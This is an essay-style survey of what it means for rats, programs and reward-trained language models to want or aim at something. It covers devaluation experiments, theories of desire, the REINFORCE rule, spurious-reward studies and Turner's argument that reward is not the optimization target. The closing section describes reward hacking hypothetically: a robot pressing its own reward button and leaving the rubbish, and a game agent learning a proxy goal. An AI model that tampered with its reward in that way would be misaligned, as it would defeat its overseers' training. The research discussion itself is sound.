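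The evidence supports only the claim that something in the rat links pressing with one particular food, and that the food's present value affects whether the rat presses. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) write, with suitable caution, of "belief-like" and "desire-like" representations, which define how probable and how valuable states of the world are. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, suggests that the belief and desire criteria carry "some unnecessary theoretical overhead". That may be right, but any replacement still has to identify the rat's state by reference to the pellet, or it won't predict which group of rats stops pressing.

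Some behaviourists prefer to attribute goals only to creatures that can talk. *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) analyses having a goal as behaviour under the control of verbal rules. This analysis fits a person who has resolved to run a marathon, but it doesn't apply to the rats, which have no language.

### Habits and models

Adams reported in 1982 that rats lose this sensitivity with practice. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less if the food had since become unpleasant. After 500, they pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. Psychologists call the less practised rats' pressing goal-directed and the more practised rats' pressing a habit. So by Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, a rat can press a lever because it wants food, and a few weeks later press it out of habit instead, although the presses look the same.

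Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when a rat stops experiencing a correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets, not because of practice itself. After long training, a rat presses steadily, so it no longer experiences getting more food when it presses more, or less when it presses less. He pointed out that rats form habits after less training if the schedule keeps this correlation low. If food becomes available only about once a minute, for instance, a rat that doubles its pressing earns hardly any more. But extensive training doesn't always produce a habit, as Rescorla and Colwill reported in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (1985).

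Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between model-free and model-based learning. A model-free learner stores how well each action has turned out in each situation. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how rewarding that outcome is. When it has to choose, it uses this information to work out each action's value, as a chess player looks ahead through possible moves. Julia Haas's *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind* explains how researchers came to apply this distinction to animals.

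If a pellet is worth 1, a fully trained model-free learner stores a value of 1 for pressing the lever. When illness reduces the pellet's worth to 0, that stored value doesn't change until the learner presses again and gets a bad result, so it keeps pressing. A model-based learner stores "pressing leads to a pellet" and "a pellet is worth 1" separately. Once illness reduces the second entry to 0, it calculates that pressing is worth 0 and stops. Its first entry is close to what MacCorquodale and Meehl called an expectancy, while the model-free learner has only the single value that prediction errors correct.

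Model-based and model-free learning don't correspond exactly to goals and habits. Peter Dayan proposed a method in 1993 in which the learner stores how often each later situation follows the present one, and multiplies this by what those situations are now worth. The learner would pass the devaluation test without looking ahead step by step, but would be slow to notice that a familiar route no longer led to the same place. According to *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, no coherent theory explains how the two systems work together, and people disagree about what "model-based" and "model-free" imply.

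Habits have also been hard to produce in human volunteers. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that in five experiments, longer training failed to make people insensitive to devaluation. But people may still have habits. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues found that after days of practice, people who had to respond very quickly often made a response that was no longer correct, though they got it right with a little more time. Perhaps people in the laboratory usually have time to override a habit. We can't yet assume that the change Adams found in rats also happens in people.

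### Defining desire by reward

Heyes and Dickinson looked for behaviour that would justify the word "wants", while other theorists define wanting in terms of reward.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Without "believes", the theory would count someone with a tendency to stutter as desiring to stutter, but including the word makes the definition of one mental term depend on another. The philosopher Warren Quinn raised a different difficulty with Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on.

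Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sorts the main theories of desire by whether they treat action, pleasure or reward-based learning as essential to it. He holds the third view, that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. He considers action and pleasure common effects of desire, but thinks a creature could desire something without them.

In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) retells an example from Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly. Juan, a beginner, is dancing with an experienced partner. He steps back at the right moment and she smiles. If his brain represents the smile and responds with a positive learning signal, which makes the same step more likely next time, then the smile was a reward, and Juan wanted it or something it stood for, such as her approval. He can have this desire while he is asleep, because it consists in how his brain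 is wired. Pober compares such a desire to a light bulb that stays connected to its switch when it is off.

Some evidence suggests that a reward need not be pleasurable. Tan describes a 1991 experiment in *Can machines have desires?* in which heroin users could press a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes to get an injection. They did so for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose they had rated as worthless, but not for salt water. Tan concludes that the morphine was a reward they didn't enjoy.

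Schroeder's theory covers only what a creature wants for its own sake. Haas proposes a broader theory, in which desiring something means assigning it either reward or expected value, below the level of conscious thought. Grinding coffee beans isn't rewarding in itself, but it has expected value because coffee follows. On Haas's theory, a person can therefore want to grind the beans.

Pober's account of wanting replaces received reward entirely with expected reward. His example is Marge, who is sure she will hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. On Schroeder's theory, she seems to have wanted frog legs all along, because her brain was already organised to treat them as a reward. On Pober's, she wants them only once her reward system predicts that they will be rewarding.

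These theories also differ on Adams's highly practised rats. A rat that has turned against pellets no longer treats them as a reward, so on Schroeder's theory it presses the lever without wanting pellets. On Haas's theory it may still want to press the lever, since the stored value of pressing hasn't changed. This desire is slightly strange, but people who check their phones without hoping to find anything may have a similar one.

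### Circles, and Dretske's red pellets

Defining desire in terms of reward would be circular if "reward" meant something the creature wants. Arpaly and Schroeder avoid this by defining a reward as whatever triggers a particular kind of learning, in which a signal reflects the difference between received and expected reward. That difference is calculated by subtraction, as in the dopamine account, and doesn't presuppose a desire.

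Haas points out a gap in this account, which Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward. In a video game, the designer decides how many points each event is worth. An animal that eats an apple gets no points, only the taste, which something in the animal has to convert into a reward. If we could explain that conversion only by saying that the animal likes apples, the explanation would be circular again. Evolution may have supplied mechanisms that do the converting, but Haas leaves open how they work.

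Schroeder's definition also uses the word "representations", so it still relies on states that are about something. He developed his theory from the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who tried in a 1988 book to explain such states through learning. For example, a bird may learn to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when the bird sees a red pellet. At first this state has no particular effect. But pecking in that state gets the bird food it likes, so learning connects the state to pecking, and it does so *because* the state goes with red pellets. Dretske held that from then on the state represents red pellets and the bird pecks for a reason, since what the state indicates helps explain why it now causes pecking.

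None of this assumes that the bird already has thoughts, since Dretske's conditions involve only a correlation, a cause and a process of learning. The pellets must be rewarding, but Skinner's test can establish that, and Meehl's requirement that they strengthen other responses keeps the explanation from being empty. Dretske's account therefore seems to avoid circularity. The more serious worry is that it applies to too many things.

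Dretske required learning partly to exclude simple devices and plants. A thermostat has an internal state that occurs at low temperatures and turns on the heating, and the scarlet gilia, a wildflower, changes colour at the height of summer. Neither learned to do so. Dennett asked why learning should matter when evolution or design can produce the same arrangement, which is hard to answer.

### Which programs have goals

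Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets Dennett's question aside and argues that Dretske's account is too broad even with the learning requirement, because it includes AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Through training, AlexNet comes to answer "panda" when it is in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it does so because of that correlation. AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but it doesn't pursue anything, so it is no more an agent than a heart is.

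AlexNet learned by supervised learning. After each picture, the training procedure compared the network's answer with the correct label and adjusted the network. The answer had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system's only feedback is a number, the reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. It may have to do something that brings no reward now to reach a situation where it can get a large one.

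Butlin illustrates this with a program that learned to play Atari video games. The program stores a value for each action in each situation and corrects each value by the temporal-difference error, calculated here from the values of actions. Suppose entering a corridor scores nothing and has a stored value of 0, but the best action inside it has a value of 10. With a discount of 0.9, the error for entering is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The program becomes more likely to enter the corridor because of what entering leads to.

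Butlin counts a system as an agent if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs, and if the process that produces its outputs uses information about how they affect later inputs, in a way that serves to increase reward over a whole episode. Agents in this sense have goals. Their history has given the whole system, and not only its parts, a standard of success.

By this test, a program that repeatedly chooses among slot machines and learns which pays best is not generally an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces. A program that plans with a map its programmer supplied isn't an agent either, because it hasn't learned. A program that learned by reinforcement remains an agent after its engineers switch off further learning, because that history still explains what it does.

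The hardest case for Butlin is a copy of a game-playing agent. Engineers could record everything the agent does and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The two would make the same moves, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent. He argues that if we looked only at the moment of choice, we would struggle to distinguish AlexNet from the Atari program, since neither does much reasoning before it responds.

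That is a good reason to care about history when explaining why the system exists in its present form, but it is less persuasive when predicting what the system will do. Someone who plays against the copy should have the same expectations of it as of the original. The slot-machine case also raises a difficulty, because a pigeon that repeatedly chooses between the same two keys faces much the same problem as the program. Butlin can say that the pigeon is an agent because of everything else it has learned, but it would be odd if this were the only reason to say that it pecks for food.

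Butlin makes clear that his "goals" differ from those psychologists test for. Adams's highly practised rats fail the devaluation test but would still have goals in his sense, because they learned to press for what pressing brought. Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), adds a more demanding grade. Systems that use a model to search ahead through possible actions, he argues, are capable of something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

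Butlin would not count a language model that has only learned to predict the next word of existing text as an agent, because during training its predictions never changed what it read next. But in reinforcement learning on whole answers or long tasks, each word affects what the model has to continue from, and the reward depends on the sequence. Models trained this way seem to meet his conditions, though we can't infer from this whether their goal is the designer's goal, a high grade or something else.

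### If simple programs have desires

Many philosophers think that a being with desires has interests, and that we should give those interests some weight. If they are right, if desire is a matter of reward, and if we can define reward without mental terms, then we may have to give some weight to the interests of the robot that collects cans. The robot, or a simulated version that a programmer could write in an afternoon, satisfies Schroeder's definition if it represents a can as collected and this representation produces the +1 that changes its policy.

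The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a learning-based theory of desire allows desires in a creature that by its nature can't move or feel, which is likely to seem outlandish. Tan accepts a similar conclusion, arguing that a common kind of learning program can represent things as rewards and so can plausibly have desires. Such a program has an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how well things are going and sends a learning signal. Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics, argued in 2014 that present-day reinforcement-learning programs have a very small but nonzero moral importance. He relied less on a definition of desire than on the chance that such programs are slightly sentient.

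One can also accept that the robot has desires but deny that anything follows about how to treat it. People came to think that desires matter by dealing with creatures that also suffer, hope and mind what happens to them. If a theorist defines "desire" only by its effect on learning, the word covers things that do none of this, and our reasons for caring about desires may not extend to them.

Others set stricter conditions for desire. The philosopher Galen Strawson requires consciousness, since he holds that nothing unconscious can be about anything. He ties desire to pleasure and displeasure, so creatures that could feel but never act would have desires, and an unfeeling robot would not. Schroeder instead explains pleasure in terms of desire, as sensing an increase in how far one's desires are satisfied. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this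 claim arbitrary. In 2024, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including Butlin, treated consciousness and robust agency as two separate routes by which an AI system might come to matter morally.

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk that develops a late idea of Dennett's, adds the condition that a system really cares about something only if its desires are built from the simpler desires of its components. A company that replaces an employee still aims at profit, but a club that gains new members may change its aims, because those aims come from what its members want. Someone might satisfy the company's profit motive by altering a spreadsheet, but to fake satisfying the club's aims, they would have to deceive each member separately. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is like the company, and language models may be too.

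This looks like another endless series of little men, each of whom wants something. The proposal ends the series with an idea from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, in which two physical processes help keep each other going. Such a pair maintains itself, which a thermostat doesn't do, and a machine could in principle have parts of this sort. It is less clear why being hard to deceive should matter morally. A program with twenty separate reward signals would be harder to fool than a program with one, but few people would feel worse about switching it off.

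The test for wanting devised by the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson requires behaviour to follow from a belief and a desire together. It would exclude the simplest model-free programs, but a model-based program small enough to print on a page can pass it. Butlin describes one that keeps a table of what each action leads to and another of how rewarding each situation is, and looks ahead a fixed number of steps. If the entry for pellets changes from 1 to 0, the program stops pressing without having to press again first, as the rats did after 100 rewarded presses.

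## 1992 onward: Objectives and rewards in learning algorithms

A program can learn from reward without storing a table of what each action leads to, or even a value for any action. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) described a family of such programs and named it REINFORCE. Engineers now use more elaborate versions of REINFORCE to train language models by reward.

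*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the field's word "reward" to operant conditioning and the law of effect. Williams's rule is much like an algebraic version of that law, since it scales the change in an action's probability by the reward that followed. But Williams also proved that the rule tends to increase average reward. We can therefore describe the same code in terms of what has just happened or in terms of a quantity it is supposed to maximise.

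### One rule with two descriptions

Suppose a program chooses between two actions, A and B, and its policy contains a single adjustable number, the log-odds of A. This is the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. At 0 the actions are equally likely, and a higher number makes A more likely. After each choice the program receives a reward and applies the rule

change in log-odds = step size × (reward − baseline) × (choice − probability of A)

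Here "choice" is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the last bracket is positive after A and negative after B. The baseline is a number the designer may subtract from every reward. It can be 0 for now.

Suppose a program chooses between actions A and B, each with a probability of 0.5. The step size is 0.4, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. If the program chooses A, A's log-odds rise by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, which raises its probability to about 55%. If the program chooses B, the log-odds change by 0.4 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0. Someone could do this arithmetic without being told that the program maximises anything.

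To reach the second description, we average over the choices the program might make. The last bracket in the rule is the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability, meaning how fast that logarithm changes as the log-odds rise. The average change is therefore

step size × sum over actions of [probability × (reward − baseline) × slope of log probability]

The slope of a probability's logarithm is the slope of the probability divided by the probability, so the first factor cancels:

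step size × sum over actions of [(reward − baseline) × slope of probability]

The two probabilities always add up to 1. If one rises, the other falls by the same amount, so their slopes add up to 0, and the baseline drops out. That leaves

average change = step size × slope of average reward

In the example, the slope of average reward is 0.25, and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The result is also the average of the two changes we worked out by hand, +0.2 and 0.

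Williams proved the result for networks with many adjustable numbers, and for tasks in which one reward arrives after many steps. The objective function is the mathematical expectation of reward, which the program never calculates. Williams points out that this quantity is unknown to the learning system, and that the rule climbs it without estimating the slope or storing the information needed for an estimate. So a designer who says that REINFORCE maximises reward is summarising a theorem about averages. The theorem doesn't require anything in the program to represent or want high reward.

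### Whether B's outcome is a reinforcer

Adding 1 to both rewards gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Their average, 1.5, then becomes the baseline.

| Rewards for A and B | Baseline | Change after A | Change after B | Average change | What B's outcome does to B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | Nothing |
| 2 and 1 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | Makes it more likely |
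| 2 and 1 | 1.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | Makes it less likely |

In every row A earns one unit more than B, so the objective function ranks the actions the same way. The log-odds also move towards A by the same amount on average. But if we apply Skinner's test to the program's next choice, B's outcome is neutral in the first row, a reinforcer in the second and a punisher in the third. Someone who knows only that the program maximises average reward can't tell which of the three B's outcome is.

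Counting choices over a long session could mislead an experimenter. In the second row, each choice of B makes the next one more likely, but B will usually become rarer because A's outcome strengthens A by more and the two actions compete. To see that B's outcome is a reinforcer, the experimenter would have to check the probabilities right after the program chooses B, or compare this program with one that gets nothing for B.

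The rows also differ in how reliably the program learns. With rewards of 2 and 1 and no baseline, the first three choices are all B about one time in six, which raises B's probability to 63%. The program then chooses B more often, and each choice of B makes B more likely still. A program of this kind can settle permanently on the worse action, even though its average change always favours the better one. Williams compares this to a random walk with a slight drift, which can end at the wrong side. With a baseline of 1.5, every choice moves the log-odds towards A.

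### The baseline as an expectation

Williams suggested using a running estimate of upcoming reward as the baseline. After each reward, the program moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards that reward, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does for a single cue that is always present. The quantity in the rule's first bracket is then a prediction error. A reward of 1 weakens B in the third row because it is less than the 1.5 expected from past rewards.

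The baseline is an expectation in the sense of a stored estimate, but its accuracy matters little. The proof holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the program's current choice, including 0 or a million. With two actions, if the baseline is between the two rewards, every choice shifts the log-odds toward the action with the higher reward.

Williams noted that the baseline that minimises variation in the updates is generally not the average reward. Suppose A's probability has reached 0.9, with rewards still at 2 for A and 1 for B, so that the average reward is 1.9. With 1.9 as the baseline, choosing A adds 0.004 to the log-odds of A and choosing B adds 0.324, for an average change of 0.036. With a baseline of 1.1, either choice adds 0.036. In Peter Dayan's simulations, however, using the baseline that minimises variation made learning only slightly faster.

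The monkey's stored values for the green and red lights determined which light it reached for, so a wrong value could make it miss out on juice. This program's choices depend only on the log-odds, and a baseline estimate of 1.1 when the true value is 1.9 does no harm. This difference weakens the case that the baseline is about future reward, even though the program computes it much as the monkey computed its values.

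Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a related point to argue against equating an agent's happiness with the reward it receives. If a designer adds a positive constant to every reward, the best actions are still best and the others are worse by the same amounts as before, but happiness defined as reward would rise. Setting aside whether the agent experiences anything, they proposed defining happiness as the temporal-difference error instead. This error returns to what it was once the agent's estimates have adjusted to the added constant. In the example, raising the rewards from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1 raises the average from 0.5 to 1.5, so a program that subtracts the average makes the same changes as before.

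Adding a constant to every reward matters when the program can affect how many rewards it collects. Suppose a program gets −1 for each step in a maze until it finds the exit. It does best by leaving quickly. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, each step brings +1, and the program does best by never leaving.

### Whether a reward can express any goal

An objective function needs a reward signal, which someone has to choose. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some suitable reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions goals must meet for this to be true.

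They first separate two cases that the hypothesis combines. In one, the goals are the agent's own preferences about what it observes and does, and the reward can be calculated from its observations. In the other, the goals belong to a designer, who may see things the agent doesn't and sends it a number as the reward. For instance, an office manager might notice that the robot has pushed a can behind a plant when the robot's camera shows only a clean floor.

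In both cases Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of gambles between histories. The ranking has to meet five conditions. The first four are the standard ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for rational preference:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: the ranking never runs in a circle.
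- Independence: anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

The fifth condition is about time. Putting the same step before two different histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step but not on what follows it. If a minute's wait halves the advantage of collecting three cans over collecting one, it must halve every other advantage too.

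Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking meets all five conditions if and only if there is a reward and a discount factor for each step such that

value of a history = reward for its first step + discount × value of the rest

and better histories have higher values. The ranking fixes the rewards except for a positive multiplier. It doesn't leave the designer free to add a constant, because it compares histories of different lengths, as in the maze.

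Some ordinary goals fail the conditions. Suppose the office manager wants as many cans as possible, provided the robot breaks no more than one cup a day on average. Each day, the robot collects five cans and breaks one cup under plan A, collects ten cans and breaks two cups under plan B, and does nothing under plan C. The manager prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But alternating B with C averages five cans and one broken cup a day, which is within the limit and better than the 2.5 cans from alternating A with C. Mixing each plan with C therefore reverses the manager's preference, which violates independence. Adding a fixed penalty for each broken cup doesn't solve the problem. If each can earns a reward of 1, the penalty must be more than 5 for A to beat B, but less than 5 for A to beat doing nothing.

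Other goals can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the robot's latest step, because they also depend on what it did earlier. For example, a manager might want the robot to keep left in one corridor and right in another, without caring which is which. An easy remedy here is to include a record of the robot's earlier choice in the situation that the reward depends on.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) accept the theorem, which David Abel had also worked on, but object mainly to completeness. They argue that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable, and that a designer who writes a reward function has to pretend they are. They also argue that a ranking is only one way to describe a goal, and that researchers should consider others, such as logical conditions that behaviour must satisfy.

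A robot's choice between two options doesn't show whether they were equally good or impossible to compare, so the fact that it will do one or the other in any case doesn't establish that it ranks them. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish these possibilities. If a walk on the beach and a breakfast are equally good, adding a free coffee should make the breakfast better than the walk, but it may not if the two are incomparable.

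Even where the five conditions hold, the theorem doesn't define goals without mental terms, because it assumes preferences and shows that a reward can encode them. The designer of the two-action program prefers A and can express this with rewards of 1 and 0, but the theorem doesn't show whether a system trained on those rewards would come to aim at A, at reward, or at nothing.

The theorem also assumes a single, stable ranking. Designers of language models often train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. Lambert and colleagues point out that this reward combines the judgements of many people, whose preferences drift over time. There may be no single ranking for the reward to encode.

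### Rewards from a coin toss

If average reward is what a training procedure increases, what happens when every policy earns the same average reward? Researchers often train language models on mathematics problems with a program that gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced these rewards with coin tosses. A model that solved every problem would then get an average reward of 0.5, and so would a model that wrote nonsense, so the slope of average reward is zero everywhere.

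Individual updates still change the model. In the two-action program with a baseline of 0.5, choosing A moves the log-odds by +0.1 if the coin gives 1 and by −0.1 if it gives 0, and choosing B does the reverse. A reward of 1 therefore strengthens the preceding choice, so the law of effect applies to each choice. But the average change is zero, and the theorem gives no reason to expect progress in any direction.

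Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which at first solved 49.4% of the problems in the standard MATH-500 test. Training with correct rewards added 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only certain wrong answers added 24.1, and assigning rewards by coin toss added 21.4. When they set the coin so that every reward was 0, nothing changed, which follows mathematically. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly gained little from random or wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

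Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a part of the training procedure that limits how far a round of updates can raise the probability of a word, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A word with a probability of 50% can reach 60%, while one with a probability of 1% can reach only 1.2%. They calculated that clipping stops the effects of random rewards from cancelling out, and argued that the remaining effect favours what the model already tends to do.

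This Qwen model often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, against 28.0% of the rest. After training with coin-toss rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues present code as one example of a useful habit that training can amplify, and mention less repetition as another.

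They also ran the training without clipping and saw no comparable rise in 650 steps, although runs varied widely. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite with the same model. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and they calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less to the updates than the rest did.

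That calculation is less decisive than it looks, because with coin-toss rewards most of the update is noise that averages to zero, while a small push in a constant direction adds up. Over hundreds of steps, each with about two thousand answers, the push could matter more than the noise. The conflicting experiments are a bigger problem for the clipping account.

Chen and colleagues think what matters is how good the model already is. Suppose it writes 16 answers to a problem. They measure the harm done by random rewards as the encouragement that correct answers would have received from a proper checker but did not get. On average this is

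correct answers × wrong answers ÷ 16

which comes to 4 if eight answers are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. In support, they report that a strong Llama-based model also improved with coin tosses, while a smaller Qwen model did not gain in the same way. But the formula only explains why strong models lose little. On their own definitions, random rewards give correct answers no net encouragement on average, however strong the model is, so a low figure for harm can't by itself account for a rise.

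### Remembered answers

The Qwen model may also have been trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that random rewards raised Qwen's score on the test but left Llama's nearly unchanged or lowered it, and attributes results like these to contaminated training data.

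Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, identified a group of components in the model's middle layers that triggers the retrieval of memorised solutions, and later layers that adapt to this shortcut. During training with uninformative rewards, the model assigned higher probability to its answers but handled the question text less well, as we would expect if it was bypassing the reasoning.

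Results from newer problems fit this account fairly well. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the developers collected the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Part of the gain on the older test may also come from a low starting score. The Qwen model is very sensitive to how a question is worded, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests that the usual format understates the model's ability before training.

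Memory can't be the whole explanation, because rewards decided by coin toss can also help with problems that nobody had written before. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic word problems and used them to train OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released copies saved at many points during its original training on text. The researchers rewarded some copies for correct answers and others by coin toss.

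| Copy of OLMo-2 | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, coin tosses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in its first stage of training | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of the first stage | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Soon after the second stage began | Not shown here | 26.8 points |

In the second stage, the developers trained the model on selected, higher-quality text. The gain of 26.8 points started from 13.5% and came from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from that stage, the average change from coin tosses ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points for only three copies. Random rewards are therefore a very unreliable way to improve a model, though the improvement is sometimes large.

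Average accuracy can rise somewhat even if the updates have no direction, because a model near the bottom of the scale has more room to rise than to fall. Suppose a program has a 13.5% chance of choosing the right action, and a coin toss moves its log-odds up or down by 1. Its chance becomes 29.8% or 5.4%, which averages 17.6%. This effect can't be the main explanation, though, because the copy from the end of the first stage started at 2.5%, with even more room above it, and gained little.

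### The same rewards for two models

Mao and colleagues then tested whether the learner matters. They took the last copy from the first stage and an early copy from the second, and saved a set of answers written by each. They trained both copies on each set, keeping each answer's coin-toss reward the same for both copies, and repeated this 16 times.

| Answers written by | Copy trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
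|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-stage copy | First-stage copy | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| First-stage copy | Second-stage copy | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Second-stage copy | First-stage copy | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Second-stage copy | Second-stage copy | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The second-stage copy gained more from either set. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many of the rewarded answers in a set happen to be correct, and that number was the same for both copies. It may explain why the second set worked better than the first, but not why one copy gained more than the other from the same set.

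In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random strings of word fragments. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one copy's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour that the model can't yet produce reliably, and that random updates sometimes make that behaviour easier to produce. They acknowledge that the model may only be learning a better way of turning what it knows into answers. *Checking the Checkers* calls the dispute open, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

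The average-reward description is still useful in ordinary cases. It predicts that all three versions of the two-action program, which differ in what B's outcome does, will tend towards A, and no description of a single update does that. Bennett's unity condition similarly allows us to mention a goal when doing so unites episodes that otherwise have little in common, but here a proof establishes the unity and nobody has to attribute a goal to the program. However, the description predicts only a direction on average, not where a particular run will end. When every policy earns the same, it predicts nothing, even though a great deal may happen.

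Similarly, a history of reinforcement doesn't fully predict how a learner will respond to rewards. The two copies of OLMo-2 received the same rewards for the same answers, and neither had received any before. They differed only in the text they had learned to predict, because the second-stage copy had trained on more text, including some of the selected, higher-quality text. Mao and colleagues also found two copies that each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems at first, but with correct rewards one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Tolman and Honzik found the same pattern in rats in 1930, when ten days of walking through a maze without food made little difference to the rats' errors until they were given food.

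## 2022 onward: What reward-trained AI systems are optimising for

Williams proved that his rule tends to increase average reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that it is a mistake to conclude from this that a program trained with the rule is trying to get reward, and admits to having made that mistake throughout a doctorate on reinforcement learning.

Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or finish the task, but not both. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press changes the robot's policy so that it bins rubbish more often. If the robot were a reward optimiser and could reach the button, it would press it and leave the rubbish on the floor. The definition is only about choices, so a system could meet it without representing reward.

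Turner doubts that the robot would press the button. Its decisions have so far depended on things like where the rubbish is. It may later work out that pressing the button would make it press the button more and collect less rubbish. If it already aims at clean floors, that is a reason to avoid the button, much as people who love their families have a reason to avoid heroin.

Turner argues that training need not produce systems that pursue reward, even though it selects for high reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting rewards. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it did not produce animals that aim to pass them on as much as possible.

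Mathematicians have also proved that some learning methods eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume that the learner explores far more than any real one could. A robot that tried every action at least once, for example, would soon wreck itself. If the proofs applied to people, and cocaine were rewarding enough, everyone would eventually cross the world to take it.

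In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded a video-game program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the program learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both running right and touching the coin had led to reward, so the rewards alone didn't determine which the program would learn. We can infer little from this about language models, which are trained on text about rewards and the people who give them.

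### G0034

Turner partly blamed the word "reward", which suggests something pleasant that the system must be seeking. In the 2022 essay he replaced it with "cognition-updater", and he later preferred "reinforcement" as a fairly neutral word. He also recommends "policy" instead of "agent". He writes that calling a trained network an agent before looking at how it works is like a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal".

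In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner extended this complaint to much of the field's vocabulary and quoted a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott had noticed that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "understand" and "goal", and then fooled themselves about what they had built. He advised them to call the main loop something like G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it carried out part of understanding.

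This removes a bad reason for thinking a program has goals but, like renaming "reward" as *x*, it can't show that the program has none.

Some readers thought Turner's criticism was misdirected. One wrote that by "expectation" they meant a weighted average, and did not want to add a caveat each time. This reader proposed that critics wait until someone draws a false conclusion, then expose the mistake by restating the argument in plainer terms. Turner answered that he had reached his view in roughly this way, by talking to people who used these words and finding mistakes in their reasoning that matched the words.

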